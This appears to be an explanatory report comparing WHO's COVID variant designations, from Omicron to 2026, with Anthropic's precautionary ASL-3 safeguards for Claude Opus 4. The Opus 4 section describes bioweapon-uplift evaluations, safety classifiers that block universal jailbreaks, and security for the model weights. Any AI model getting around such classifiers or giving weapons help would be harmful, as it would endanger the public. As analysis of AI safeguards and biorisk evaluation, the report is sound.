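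Escape from immunity may also be why Omicron grew so fast. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people are immune to Delta, so that it can infect 20. A variant that gets past the immunity of half of those 80 can infect 60, three times as many, even if it is no more contagious. If only 40 in 100 are immune, even complete escape raises the number from 60 to 100, which is less than double. Gauteng was closer to the first case. *South African Population Immunity and Severe Covid-19 with Omicron Variant* (Madhi, Kwatra and colleagues, 2022) found antibodies in 73% of 7,010 people whose blood was tested there, mostly before the wave. Viana and colleagues concluded that partial immune escape was a major driver of the spread, but they could not tell whether Omicron was also more contagious.

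Vaccines lost much of their protection against infection but less of their protection against serious illness. *Using survey data to estimate the impact of the omicron variant* cites Danish figures that put the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine's effectiveness against infection in the first month after two doses at 55.2% for Omicron, compared with 86.7% for Delta. Stowe, Andrews and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines against Omicron and Delta hospitalisation* that in England a third dose cut emergency admissions with Omicron among people aged 18 to 64 by up to 82.4%, but by only 53.6% after 15 weeks or more. WHO had guessed about right when it wrote in its technical brief that it was "reasonable to assume" some protection against severe disease, though its public statement the same day said without qualification that vaccines remained effective.

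Severity took longest to assess, as it had with Delta. Wolter, Jassat and colleagues (2022), in *Early assessment of the clinical severity of the SARS-CoV-2 omicron variant*, linked South African test results to hospital records and used the missing S gene signal to identify Omicron. They needed hospital data up to 21 December, almost four weeks after the designation. Nyberg and colleagues followed 1.5 million cases in England and compared people of similar age, region, vaccination status and test date. In the table, values below 1 mean a lower risk with Omicron, or lower odds in the South African rows.

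| Study | Outcome and comparison | Omicron relative to the comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Wolter and colleagues | Admission, compared with other infections at the same time | 0.2 (0.1–0.3) |
| Wolter and colleagues | Severe disease once in hospital, compared with earlier Delta patients | 0.3 (0.2–0.5) |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Admission, compared with Delta | 0.41 (0.39–0.43) |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Admission, unvaccinated people only | 0.30 (0.28–0.32) |
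| Nyberg and colleagues | Admission, children under 10 | 1.10 (0.85–1.42) |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Death within 28 days, compared with Delta | 0.31 (0.26–0.37) |

Some of the South African difference reflects immunity from earlier waves rather than a milder virus. The English figures for unvaccinated people are a better measure of the virus's own severity, and they show a wider gap between Omicron and Delta. The gap was narrower among vaccinated people because vaccines worked less well against Omicron. Young children were the exception, with no clear reduction in hospital admissions.

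### Milder cases, many deaths

Deaths in a wave equal the number of cases multiplied by the risk of death per case. If Omicron carried 0.31 times Delta's risk, it would kill as many people as Delta once it caused about 3.2 times as many cases. At the growth rate in Gauteng, Omicron would reach that ratio about five days after causing as many cases as Delta.

Omicron did cause far more cases in many places. WHYY's *WHO* reported 90 million cases worldwide in the ten weeks after the variant's discovery, more than in all of 2020. By February 2022, WHO had counted 500,000 deaths since the designation, according to South China Morning Post's *WHO laments 500,000 Covid-19 deaths since Omicron*. Delta caused some of those deaths, since it was still dominant in most countries in early December. Japan's insurance records give a cleaner comparison. The share of patients who died fell in the Omicron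 wave, but so many more people caught the virus that total deaths rose sharply, especially among the elderly (*Outcomes of COVID-19 in the Omicron-predominant wave*).

The death toll varied a good deal with how much immunity people already had. Madhi and colleagues found that by mid-January the Omicron wave accounted for 3.3% of Gauteng's excess deaths in the pandemic, compared with 52.7% for the Delta wave. But Gauteng had acquired most of its immunity by going through earlier waves. Across 29 countries, weekly excess deaths averaged 0.86 per 100,000 people in the Omicron wave and 1.47 in earlier ones. In eight of those countries, including the United States and South Korea, they were no lower in the Omicron wave than before (*Multilayer factors associated with excess all-cause mortality*).

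The designation was not a false alarm. Omicron was less deadly than earlier variants per case, and in most countries per week, but it still killed a great many people. WHO also never said that Omicron was more severe. It cited a harmful change in how COVID-19 was spreading, which did occur, and its brief warned that a surge could overwhelm hospitals "regardless of a change in severity". People who took "variant of concern" to mean "deadlier virus" had reason to feel misled by the name, but not by WHO's explanation of the designation.

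### "Very high" risk and the travel bans

In the same brief, WHO rated the overall global risk from Omicron as "very high". The rating combined a high likelihood of further spread with consequences that might be severe, depending on properties nobody had measured. WHO said the evidence was uncertain, but unlike the UK's risk grid, its rating had no separate score for confidence, so the headline was simply "very high". WHO kept the rating in December, citing early evidence of immune escape and the high global risk from COVID-19 in general, according to *Overall risk from Omicron remains high as many questions remain, WHO says* (Thomas, 2021).

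Governments had begun restricting travel before the rating, and even before the designation. The UK announced on 25 November, hours after South Africa's briefing, that it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. The US barred most foreign travellers from eight countries in the region from 29 November. The Spokesman-Review describes global panic and a market meltdown after South Africa's announcement. Slower action by the WHO would probably not have spared the region the bans, because the discovery itself was enough to set them off.

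South Africa's foreign ministry protested on 27 November that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill at sequencing. De Oliveira had already stressed that finding the variant in South Africa did not mean it came from there. WHO had at first asked only for a "risk-based approach" to travel, which was vague enough for almost any government to say it was complying. In its travel advice of 30 November, WHO warned more bluntly that blanket bans would not stop the international spread and could discourage countries from reporting and sharing data.

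The governments argued that the bans would give them time to study the variant and give more people booster doses. This argument has some merit, because boosters worked well against serious illness, and a delay of even a week or two would have let health services give many more before the peak. The length of the delay depends on how many infected travellers a ban stops. If it stops 90% of them and cases double every three days, the epidemic has to double a little over three extra times to reach the same size, which takes about ten days. If it stops half, the delay is three days.

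Those best cases require a virus that has not yet arrived and can come from only one place, and Omicron met neither condition. Viana and colleagues estimated from the genomes that its common ancestor dated from around 9 October, more than six weeks before South Africa's report. Dutch health officials later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, and by 28 November it had reached four of WHO's six regions. The US ban also exempted citizens and permanent residents, who could carry the virus as easily as anyone else. After the first few days, travellers could bring Omicron from dozens of countries that the bans did not cover. The bans may have kept out some early cases, but they probably did not delay the wave by more than a few days.

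The UK lifted its restrictions on 15 December, and its health secretary conceded that they were less useful now that Omicron was spreading within the country. The US lifted its ban on 31 December. The White House said the ban had given scientists time to establish that existing vaccines worked against the variant. Scientists did do that work in December, but it depended much more on the early warning than on keeping South Africans out of the United States. Wellcome's *Four reasons to celebrate how scientists discovered Omicron* credits the speed and openness of southern African scientists with giving the rest of the world time to prepare.

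Every country benefited from the warning, but the travel bans fell only on the few that had given it or were nearby. A government that expects the same treatment next time has a reason to delay a report until it is certain, or to sequence less. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether any government has done so, because a deliberately late report looks the same as a late discovery. South Africa was not deterred, and in April 2022 its scientists openly reported two more fast-growing branches of Omicron, BA.4 and BA.5. But its network of laboratories is unusually strong and independent, so its example is weak evidence of what a government with tighter control over its scientists would do.

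## Variants that faded, and how their labels were withdrawn

WHO gave Greek letters to 13 variants in 2021, and eight of them faded without becoming variants of concern in their own right. WHO withdrew each of those designations within nine months, usually because the variant had all but stopped circulating, not because anyone had shown it to be harmless.

### Eight variants of interest

The dates in the table come from WHO's *Previously circulating VOIs*. The last column draws on ECDC's *SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern as of 28 August 2026* (2026), which records whether the evidence that a variant escapes immunity comes from the variant itself or only from mutations it carries.

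| Variant | Earliest sample | Variant of interest from | Withdrawn | Evidence of immune escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | US, March 2020 | 5 March 2021 | 6 July 2021 | Variant itself |
| Zeta | Brazil, April 2020 | 17 March 2021 | 6 July 2021 | Mutations only |
| Eta | Several countries, December 2020 | 17 March 2021 | 20 September 2021 | Mutations only |
| Theta | Philippines, January 2021 | 24 March 2021 | 6 July 2021 | Mutations only |
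| Iota | US, November 2020 | 24 March 2021 | 20 September 2021 | Mutations only |
| Kappa | India, October 2020 | 4 April 2021 | 20 September 2021 | Variant itself |
| Lambda | Peru, December 2020 | 14 June 2021 | 9 March 2022 | Variant itself |
| Mu | Colombia, January 2021 | 30 August 2021 | 9 March 2022 | Mutations only |

Kappa is a partial exception, since it spent three weeks of May 2021 in the top tier as part of B.1.617.

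Six of the eight entered the tier within six weeks of WHO publishing its first written definitions. Epsilon and Zeta had existed for about a year by then, so WHO was partly working through a backlog.

All eight seem to have drawn attention because of their mutations. Five had E484K, a change in the spike protein that scientists associate with escape from antibodies, and the other three had a change at position 452. Neither change predicted well which variants would spread. Alpha became dominant in much of the world with no change at either position, and Delta did so with only the change at 452.

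### Mu: good at evading antibodies, outpaced by Delta

Mu looked like the most worrying of the eight. It combined two of Alpha's spike mutations, N501Y and P681H, with the E484K mutation found in Beta and Gamma, and antibodies from vaccinated and recovered people blocked it poorly in laboratory tests. British officials were investigating it by July 2021, before WHO named it, as shown by its code, VUI-21JUL-01, in the UK government list *SARS-CoV-2 variants of public health interest* (2021).

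There was also reason for doubt, because Theta had four of the five spike mutations that ECDC lists for Mu and had hardly spread. Evading antibodies helps a variant only where many people are immune, and for Mu it evidently did not make up for Delta's faster spread. Mu dwindled while Delta remained dominant in most of the world, and Omicron had displaced both by the time WHO withdrew Mu's label.

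Mu was designated a variant of interest on suspicion, and the suspicion about antibodies was sound, so "false alarm" is too simple a description. In August 2021, nobody could tell whether Mu could compete with Delta. It was not shown to be mild, either. ECDC's table lists "no evidence" under severity for Mu and the other seven variants, which means that ECDC has not evaluated any evidence. These variants disappeared before anyone had much reason, or enough patients, to find out how sick they made people.

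### Epsilon: one tier too high

Epsilon comes closer to a false alarm, though only in the United States. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made it a variant of concern, while WHO kept it a tier lower and the UK had it in its lowest tier by October 2021. Fox News reported at the time that CDC associated Epsilon with an increase of about 20% in transmissibility. ECDC lists the evidence for this as "unclear".

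Even if Epsilon's 20% advantage was real, it was too small to matter for long. British teams had estimated Alpha's advantage over older viruses at around 50%. A virus with a 50% advantage infects 1.25 times as many people per generation as one with a 20% advantage (1.5 ÷ 1.2). Over ten generations, or about two months, that difference compounds to a factor of nine. Epsilon's share of cases was therefore likely to fall wherever Alpha arrived, and Delta spread even faster than Alpha.

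CDC had some reason to rank Epsilon higher than others did, since the variant was spreading in California and barely at all in Europe. But a higher tier should mean a larger threat, and a small, uncertain gain in transmissibility was a weak reason to give Epsilon the same label as Alpha. WHO could also have called Epsilon a variant of concern, because its definition set no minimum increase in transmissibility.

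### Was the lower tier worth having?

WHO put eight lineages in the "of interest" tier in 2021, counting B.1.617 once. Only B.1.617 produced a variant of concern, Delta. One in eight would be a poor hit rate for a prediction, but it is reasonable for a watch list, since WHO asked countries to research these variants, not to impose restrictions. The tier is worthwhile at that rate because a head start on a variant like Delta is surely worth more than the extra research on all eight.

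The bigger problem is that the low tier gave little advance warning. B.1.617 spent 37 days in it while India's wave grew, and Omicron skipped it. So the decisions to place variants in the low tier were sound, but WHO and governments gained little from the one that proved justified.

The Greek letters also created a problem, because newspaper readers could not tell from the names that Mu was a suspected threat while Delta was filling hospitals.

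### The rules for withdrawing a label

ECDC has the most explicit rules. According to ECDC's *Changes to list of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern, variants of interest* (2024), the agency created a category of "de-escalated variants" on 22 July 2021 and moved Epsilon into it the same day. A variant qualifies if it meets at least one of three criteria:

1. It is no longer circulating.
2. It has circulated for a long time without any effect on the overall epidemiological situation.
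3. Scientific evidence demonstrates that it has no concerning properties.

In practice, ECDC relies almost entirely on the first criterion. Its list of de-escalated variants has 72 entries, and for most of them the reason given is some version of "no longer detected or detected at extremely low levels". ECDC never cites long circulation without effect. It cites reassuring evidence for only two variants, Epsilon and Alpha, and in both cases alongside a fall in circulation. For Epsilon, it noted that vaccines and treatments worked against the variant.

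Another eleven entries left the list for administrative reasons that fit none of the three criteria. For example, two were lineages that scientists had withdrawn from the naming system, and five were branches of Delta that ECDC decided to track as part of Delta.

De-escalating a variant thus rarely means retracting the original assessment. ECDC de-escalated Delta on 9 June 2022 because almost nobody in Europe was catching it any more. Its view of the virus had not changed, and the table still lists Delta as more transmissible, better at evading immunity and more severe than the variants before it.

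The United States added a similar class on 21 September 2021. CDC (2021) explained that "variants being monitored" could include two groups:

- former variants of interest or concern that had disappeared from the country or were circulating there at very low levels;
- variants that another body, such as WHO's expert group, had designated for their mutations, but that US officials did not consider a public health threat in the country.

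*CDC Adds New COVID Variant Designation (VBM)*, a copy of the announcement on the forum FluTrackers, lists ten variants in the new class, including Alpha, Beta, Gamma, Epsilon and Mu. Delta was the only variant of concern left. WHO had made Mu a variant of interest 22 days earlier and kept it in that tier for almost six months more. The two agencies were assessing different risks, since CDC considered only the risk within the United States.

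WHO's own label for a withdrawn variant is "previously circulating". It is the most modest of the three labels, because it doesn't imply anything about whether the variant was dangerous, whether the designation was right, or whether the variant's descendants could cause trouble. At least one such descendant has come back. ECDC de-escalated BA.3, a minor branch of Omicron, in August 2022. Its descendant BA.3.2, which has dozens of spike mutations, turned up in South Africa in November 2024, and WHO has monitored it since December 2025.

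### Why WHO changed its definitions in 2023

By early 2023, Omicron and its descendants had caused nearly all infections for a year, and each descendant inherited the status of variant of concern. WHO (2023) explained that the system was too coarse to compare new descendants with the original Omicron branches. A much more dangerous descendant would have had the same label as one that was fading.

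ECDC had dealt with this almost a year earlier, on 7 April 2022, when it began classifying Omicron's main branches separately so it could keep BA.1 and BA.2 in the top tier and put BA.3 in the lowest. In May it moved BA.4 and BA.5 up from "of interest" to "of concern".

WHO made the same change on 15 March 2023. It moved the Omicron parent lineage to "previously circulating", along with Alpha, Beta, Gamma and Delta, and began to assess each descendant on its own. XBB.1.5 was the first to be listed, as a variant of interest. The change left no circulating variant of concern, although almost every infection was still Omicron. WHO stressed that this did not mean Omicron had stopped being a threat. It also decided to give Greek letters only to variants of concern from then on, so the public can recognise a new one by its letter.

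WHO's *Updated working definitions and primary actions for SARS-CoV-2 variants, 4 October 2023* (2023) contains the new definitions. The main change is that, for the top tier, WHO's expert group must now carry out a risk assessment and find, with moderate or high confidence, that a variant makes disease more severe, significantly weakens vaccines' protection against severe disease, or strains health systems enough to require major public health interventions.

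The old definition required a "demonstrated" change but accepted a wide range of changes, including faster spread and trouble with diagnostic tests. The new one requires only moderate confidence but is much stricter about what must be shown. When Public Health England designated Alpha in December 2020, for example, British advisers had moderate confidence only that it spread faster. To meet the 2023 definition, they would also have had to conclude that the faster spread would overwhelm hospitals, which was a reasonable forecast at the time.

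The revision should make false alarms in the top tier rarer but late designations more likely. Severity and protection against severe disease take the longest to measure, so in the first days of a fast-moving outbreak experts could probably judge only the condition about health systems, by modelling. The 2023 definitions also lack the exception clause that Omicron's designation seems to have depended on. WHO could presumably still act early if a variant like Omicron appeared, but only by stretching or changing the definition.

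To enter WHO's lowest tier, variants under monitoring, a variant normally needs suspicious mutations and early signs of a growth advantage. Since October 2023, WHO has also allowed a variant to qualify when there are too few genomes to estimate its growth, if it has an unusually large number of mutations in the places antibodies recognise. It must also be spreading in the community in at least two countries within two to four weeks.

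That describes BA.2.86 rather well, and WHO probably had it in mind. In August 2023 this heavily mutated descendant of Omicron appeared in several countries with no known link between the cases, and WHO put it under monitoring within weeks. CIDRAP's *WHO upgrades BA.2.86*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, reports that WHO moved the variant up a tier in November, when BA.2.86 and its offshoots made up about 9% of sequences worldwide. One offshoot, JN.1, is the ancestor of most variants now circulating.

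BA.2.87.1 looked similar at first, with a long list of spike mutations and only a few known genomes, from South Africa. ECDC put it under monitoring on 2 February 2024 and removed it ten weeks later. It never appeared in Europe. Nobody could have said from the mutations alone which of the two variants would spread, so a low tier with few duties is sensible until there is more evidence.

### Variant tracking in 2026

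By early December 2026, WHO had not named a new variant of concern since Omicron, five years earlier. CDC has adopted WHO's three tiers almost word for word, and its current scheme, described in *SARS-CoV-2 Interagency Group*, no longer includes the "variants being monitored" class. ECDC's list of 28 August had no variants of concern, one variant of interest (BA.2.86) and three variants under monitoring (NB.1.8.1, XFG and BA.3.2).

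WHO's tiers depend much less on a variant's spread than they once did, as XFG shows. WHO put XFG under monitoring, the lowest tier, in June 2025. By October it accounted for 74% of sequenced infections worldwide, according to EMA's *ETF recommends updating COVID-19 vaccines to target XFG variant*, in which the EU's medicines regulator advised manufacturers to base the 2026/27 vaccines on it. XFG never left the lowest tier, although its growth alone might have made it a variant of concern under the 2021 definition.

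The low ranking appears to have been right. WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2026) found in May that the share of positive tests was lower in every WHO region than at the same time in previous years. It also found that BA.3.2 was becoming more common without the substantial increase in disease that accompanied earlier variants of interest. BA.3.2 seemed to spread less well than JN.1's descendants, which may be why it had not displaced them.

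The newest variant, PJ.2.1, is another descendant of JN.1 and was first found in Canada in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Global health officials eye spread of new COVID variant* reports that its share of US samples rose from 1.4% in August to 13.8% in October. WHO's *Risk Evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 Variant Under Monitoring* rates the additional global risk as low, "with low confidence". In laboratory tests, PJ.2.1 escaped antibodies only slightly better than other current variants, and antibodies from people with recent vaccines neutralised it. But WHO did not have enough clinical data to tell whether it causes more severe disease. Stating the confidence separately is an improvement on WHO's 2021 assessment of Omicron, which rated the risk "very high" without a separate confidence level.

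The low confidence also reflects how much less sequencing countries now do. WHO's 19 November evaluation drew on 722 genomes from 18 countries, according to Савенко (2026), *ВОЗ оценила риск от PJ.2.1 как низкий, почему наблюдение продолжается*, an article on the Russian news site Pronedra. ECDC also put PJ.2.1 under monitoring, but only four countries in the EU and European Economic Area had supplied enough data to estimate any variant's share. CDC has stopped publishing weekly variant updates. A variant as fast as Omicron could now spread much further before anyone had the evidence to place it in a tier.

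## Claude Opus 4: stricter safeguards because the risk could not be ruled out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, without having established that the model needed them. Its tests had not ruled out that Opus 4 could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon.

### The rule for uncertain models

Under the policy in force that month, Anthropic had to make a four-part case to keep a notably more capable model under its ordinary safeguards, known as ASL-2. It had to identify the most likely and most harmful ways to misuse the model, and present strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that testers working as hard as a realistic attacker, on a version without safety training, could not get useful help. Finally, it had to forecast whether the results would hold until the next round of tests.

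If Anthropic could not make that case, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". That meant applying ASL-3 and then checking that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4. According to a footnote, there could be "a substantial period" in which models might not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk.

A model reaches the weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic considered attackers who had money and up to a year but no specialist knowledge, and asked how much more they could achieve with the model than with what was online in 2023. It conceded that this comparison was hard to make and that it was unsure exactly where to set the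 threshold. Its own tests covered only biology, with an emphasis on pandemics, and it relied on government partners for chemical and nuclear risks.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers used under ASL-3. These separate AI models read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing prompts that reliably get past a model's protections. Experts had told Anthropic that an attacker would need help over a long period and many conversations, so a single leaked answer mattered much less than a method that kept working.

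The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. It expected the classifiers to need moderately more computing and to block some legitimate questions.

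### What the tests found

The most direct evidence came from a planning trial described in the system card, the test report Anthropic published with the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released on the same day) 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%. The uplift, which is each group's score divided by the control group's, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. All the participants made critical errors.

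According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the risk. This was sensible given how small the groups were. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been exactly 2.8, and Anthropic reports a margin of 13 percentage points either way on the 25% average.

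The trial could show that a model was safe enough to clear, but not that it was dangerous. Because the control group scored 25%, even a group with perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, which is below the upper line. Anthropic's alternative test for significant risk required a gain of at least 80 percentage points, and the largest possible gain was 75.

Most of the other tests also aimed to rule the threshold out. The table shows the main ones that had a numerical line.

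| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift | Acceptable up to 2.8 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge, questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
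| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |

In the two long virology tasks, the model worked alone with software tools through a series of design and planning problems. Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one of the two tasks. The knowledge tests were much less informative. Opus 4 did no better than older models on the weapons questions, and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. On the questions with images, even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts, so the test could no longer be used to rule out risk in any developer's best model.

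Deloitte's biosecurity staff also red-teamed the models for three days, trying to get dangerous help out of them, with no set pass mark. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, while Sonnet 4 had improved only a little. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested.

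Claude Sonnet 3.7, released three months earlier, had improved somewhat on the weapons-related tests, but Anthropic judged it far enough below the threshold to release under ASL-2. Opus 4 differed in its higher uplift, its results on the virology tasks and the red-teamers' reports. Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% rule-out line on both virology tasks, which placed it in a middle zone that called for more evaluation, but Anthropic still released it under ASL-2. Opus 4 got ASL-3 even though it stayed within the acceptable range in the planning trial. Anthropic based both decisions on all the evidence together, not on any single score. Both were defensible, but an outsider who knew only the published lines could not have predicted them.

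Before it had these results, Anthropic had also decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3, even if it had not determined that the model needed it. It made this decision after clearing Sonnet 3.7, because it wanted the safeguards working before they became necessary and expected to need practice in running them. In its announcement, Anthropic therefore presented the step as one its policy allowed, but once testers could not clear Opus 4, the policy required it.

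### The announcement and its critics

Anthropic called the activation a "precautionary and provisional action". It said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3, and reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further testing cleared the model. This was more careful than WHO's "very high" rating for Omicron. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave a more alarming account in an interview with TIME. He said a user could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the release, quotes both statements.

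Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the security half of ASL-3 just before having to meet it. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic reduced the range of people the standard had to stop. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated insider", defined as an employee who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. Critics also pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered.

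Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote and gave two reasons for it in its policy changelog. The first is that the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to that than a theft. The second is that only a "relatively small number" of employees could steal the weights.

Neither reason is fully convincing. An employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not patch that as it can patch a jailbreak. Having few possible thieves makes theft less likely, but a single theft would be enough to release the model. The narrower standard may still have been reasonable for a first attempt, since protecting against trusted insiders is among the hardest problems in security. The problem is that Anthropic wrote the standard,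 changed it and then judged its own compliance, all in a short time.

Obsolete raised a different complaint, that by May 2025 Anthropic had dropped a promise from its first policy. That policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what the next danger looked like before it released a model at the current level. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and that the current policy did not contain these.

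The changelog for March 2025 records that Anthropic had decided not to keep the commitment. The company argued that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels, so it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards. The argument is fair, and Anthropic did disclose the change, though not prominently.

Anthropic had tests for the next level, ASL-4, and published the results. An outside expert spent two days checking whether Opus 4 could help specialists design new biological threats, and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. On four of six computational biology tasks, the models scored clearly below the threshold for ruling out ASL-4. However, Anthropic had not yet defined the ASL-4 safeguards, which its policy said it would describe in a future update. If the follow-up tests had indicated that Opus 4 needed those safeguards, the company would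 have had no written standard to apply.

A more basic doubt was whether tests like these measure the danger at all. Ho and Berg (2025) raised it about AI developers in general three weeks after the release, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Someone who can write a good plan may still fail in the lab, where much depends on practical skills that people usually learn by watching others. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that written trials were a much weaker guide than real-world scenarios and that experts disagreed about how much hands-on skill mattered. It said it had funded longer studies to find out.

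### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest such study began five weeks after the release. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. All of them received four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone.

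The participants worked alone on five tasks in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together the tasks represented the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and did not form a complete procedure. The researchers set only the goals. Participants had to work out how to reach them and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

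The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start this meant the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added when they were released in August. Because the models ran without safety classifiers, the trial came close to testing what novices could do with Opus 4 if nothing blocked its answers, a question Anthropic had left open in May. However, the trial could not separate the effect of Opus 4 from that of the other models.

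The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded, a difference consistent with chance (P = 0.759).

None of the individual tasks showed a statistically significant difference either, though the AI group had higher success rates in four of the five. The clearest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

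After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help may therefore have made no difference or even slightly lowered the chance of success, but a multiplier much larger than 2.6 is unlikely.

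The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The similar scores on the main outcome are therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

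The way participants used the models may explain why the benefit was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells or a careful hand movement look like. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and novices have trouble noticing such mistakes. The AI group became less convinced that the models were helping between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so more skilled users might have benefited more from the same models.

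The trial suggests that Opus 4 gave the average novice much less help in the laboratory than the planning trial implied, but it does not show that ASL-3 was a false alarm. Anthropic's threshold concerns attackers with up to a year and ample funds, whereas the participants had 156 hours. The risk also depends more on what the most capable few can do than on what the average person can do, and a trial in which nine people finished provides little evidence about those few. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where an attacker might fail even with good advice.

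The designation looks early rather than wrong. Nine months later, the available evidence still did not establish whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The safeguards had modest downsides because they targeted a narrow range of questions, and Anthropic gained practice with them before releasing stronger models.

(The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with the study's design and operations. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, and funders had no authority over the design.)

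### The "zone of ambiguity"

On 24 February 2026, six days after the date on the trial paper, Anthropic published a complete rewrite of its policy. It said fixed thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, and gave biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

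Slower studies had not resolved this. Anthropic mentioned its support for an extensive laboratory trial, probably the one by Hong and colleagues, and called the results ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 days before the trial ended in August 2025, and had released Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared the following February. Long trials are therefore better for confirming a designation than for justifying its removal, because an alarming result would apply even more strongly to newer models, while a reassuring one would be little evidence that they are safe.

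In this zone, the old rule still required Anthropic to apply the safeguards. But if quick tests can no longer rule out the risk for any strong model, every strong model gets the same designation, and the label doesn't distinguish between them. WHO had the same problem when every descendant of Omicron inherited the status of variant of concern.

Uncertainty also made the designation less persuasive to others. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help convince governments and competitors to act. But it admitted that a company unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to take on burdens. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the strictest security standards without government help.

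The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections as its own commitment but moved protection against theft by states to its recommendations for the industry. The policy no longer defines future levels by fixed lists of safeguards, and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and outsiders review it in certain circumstances.

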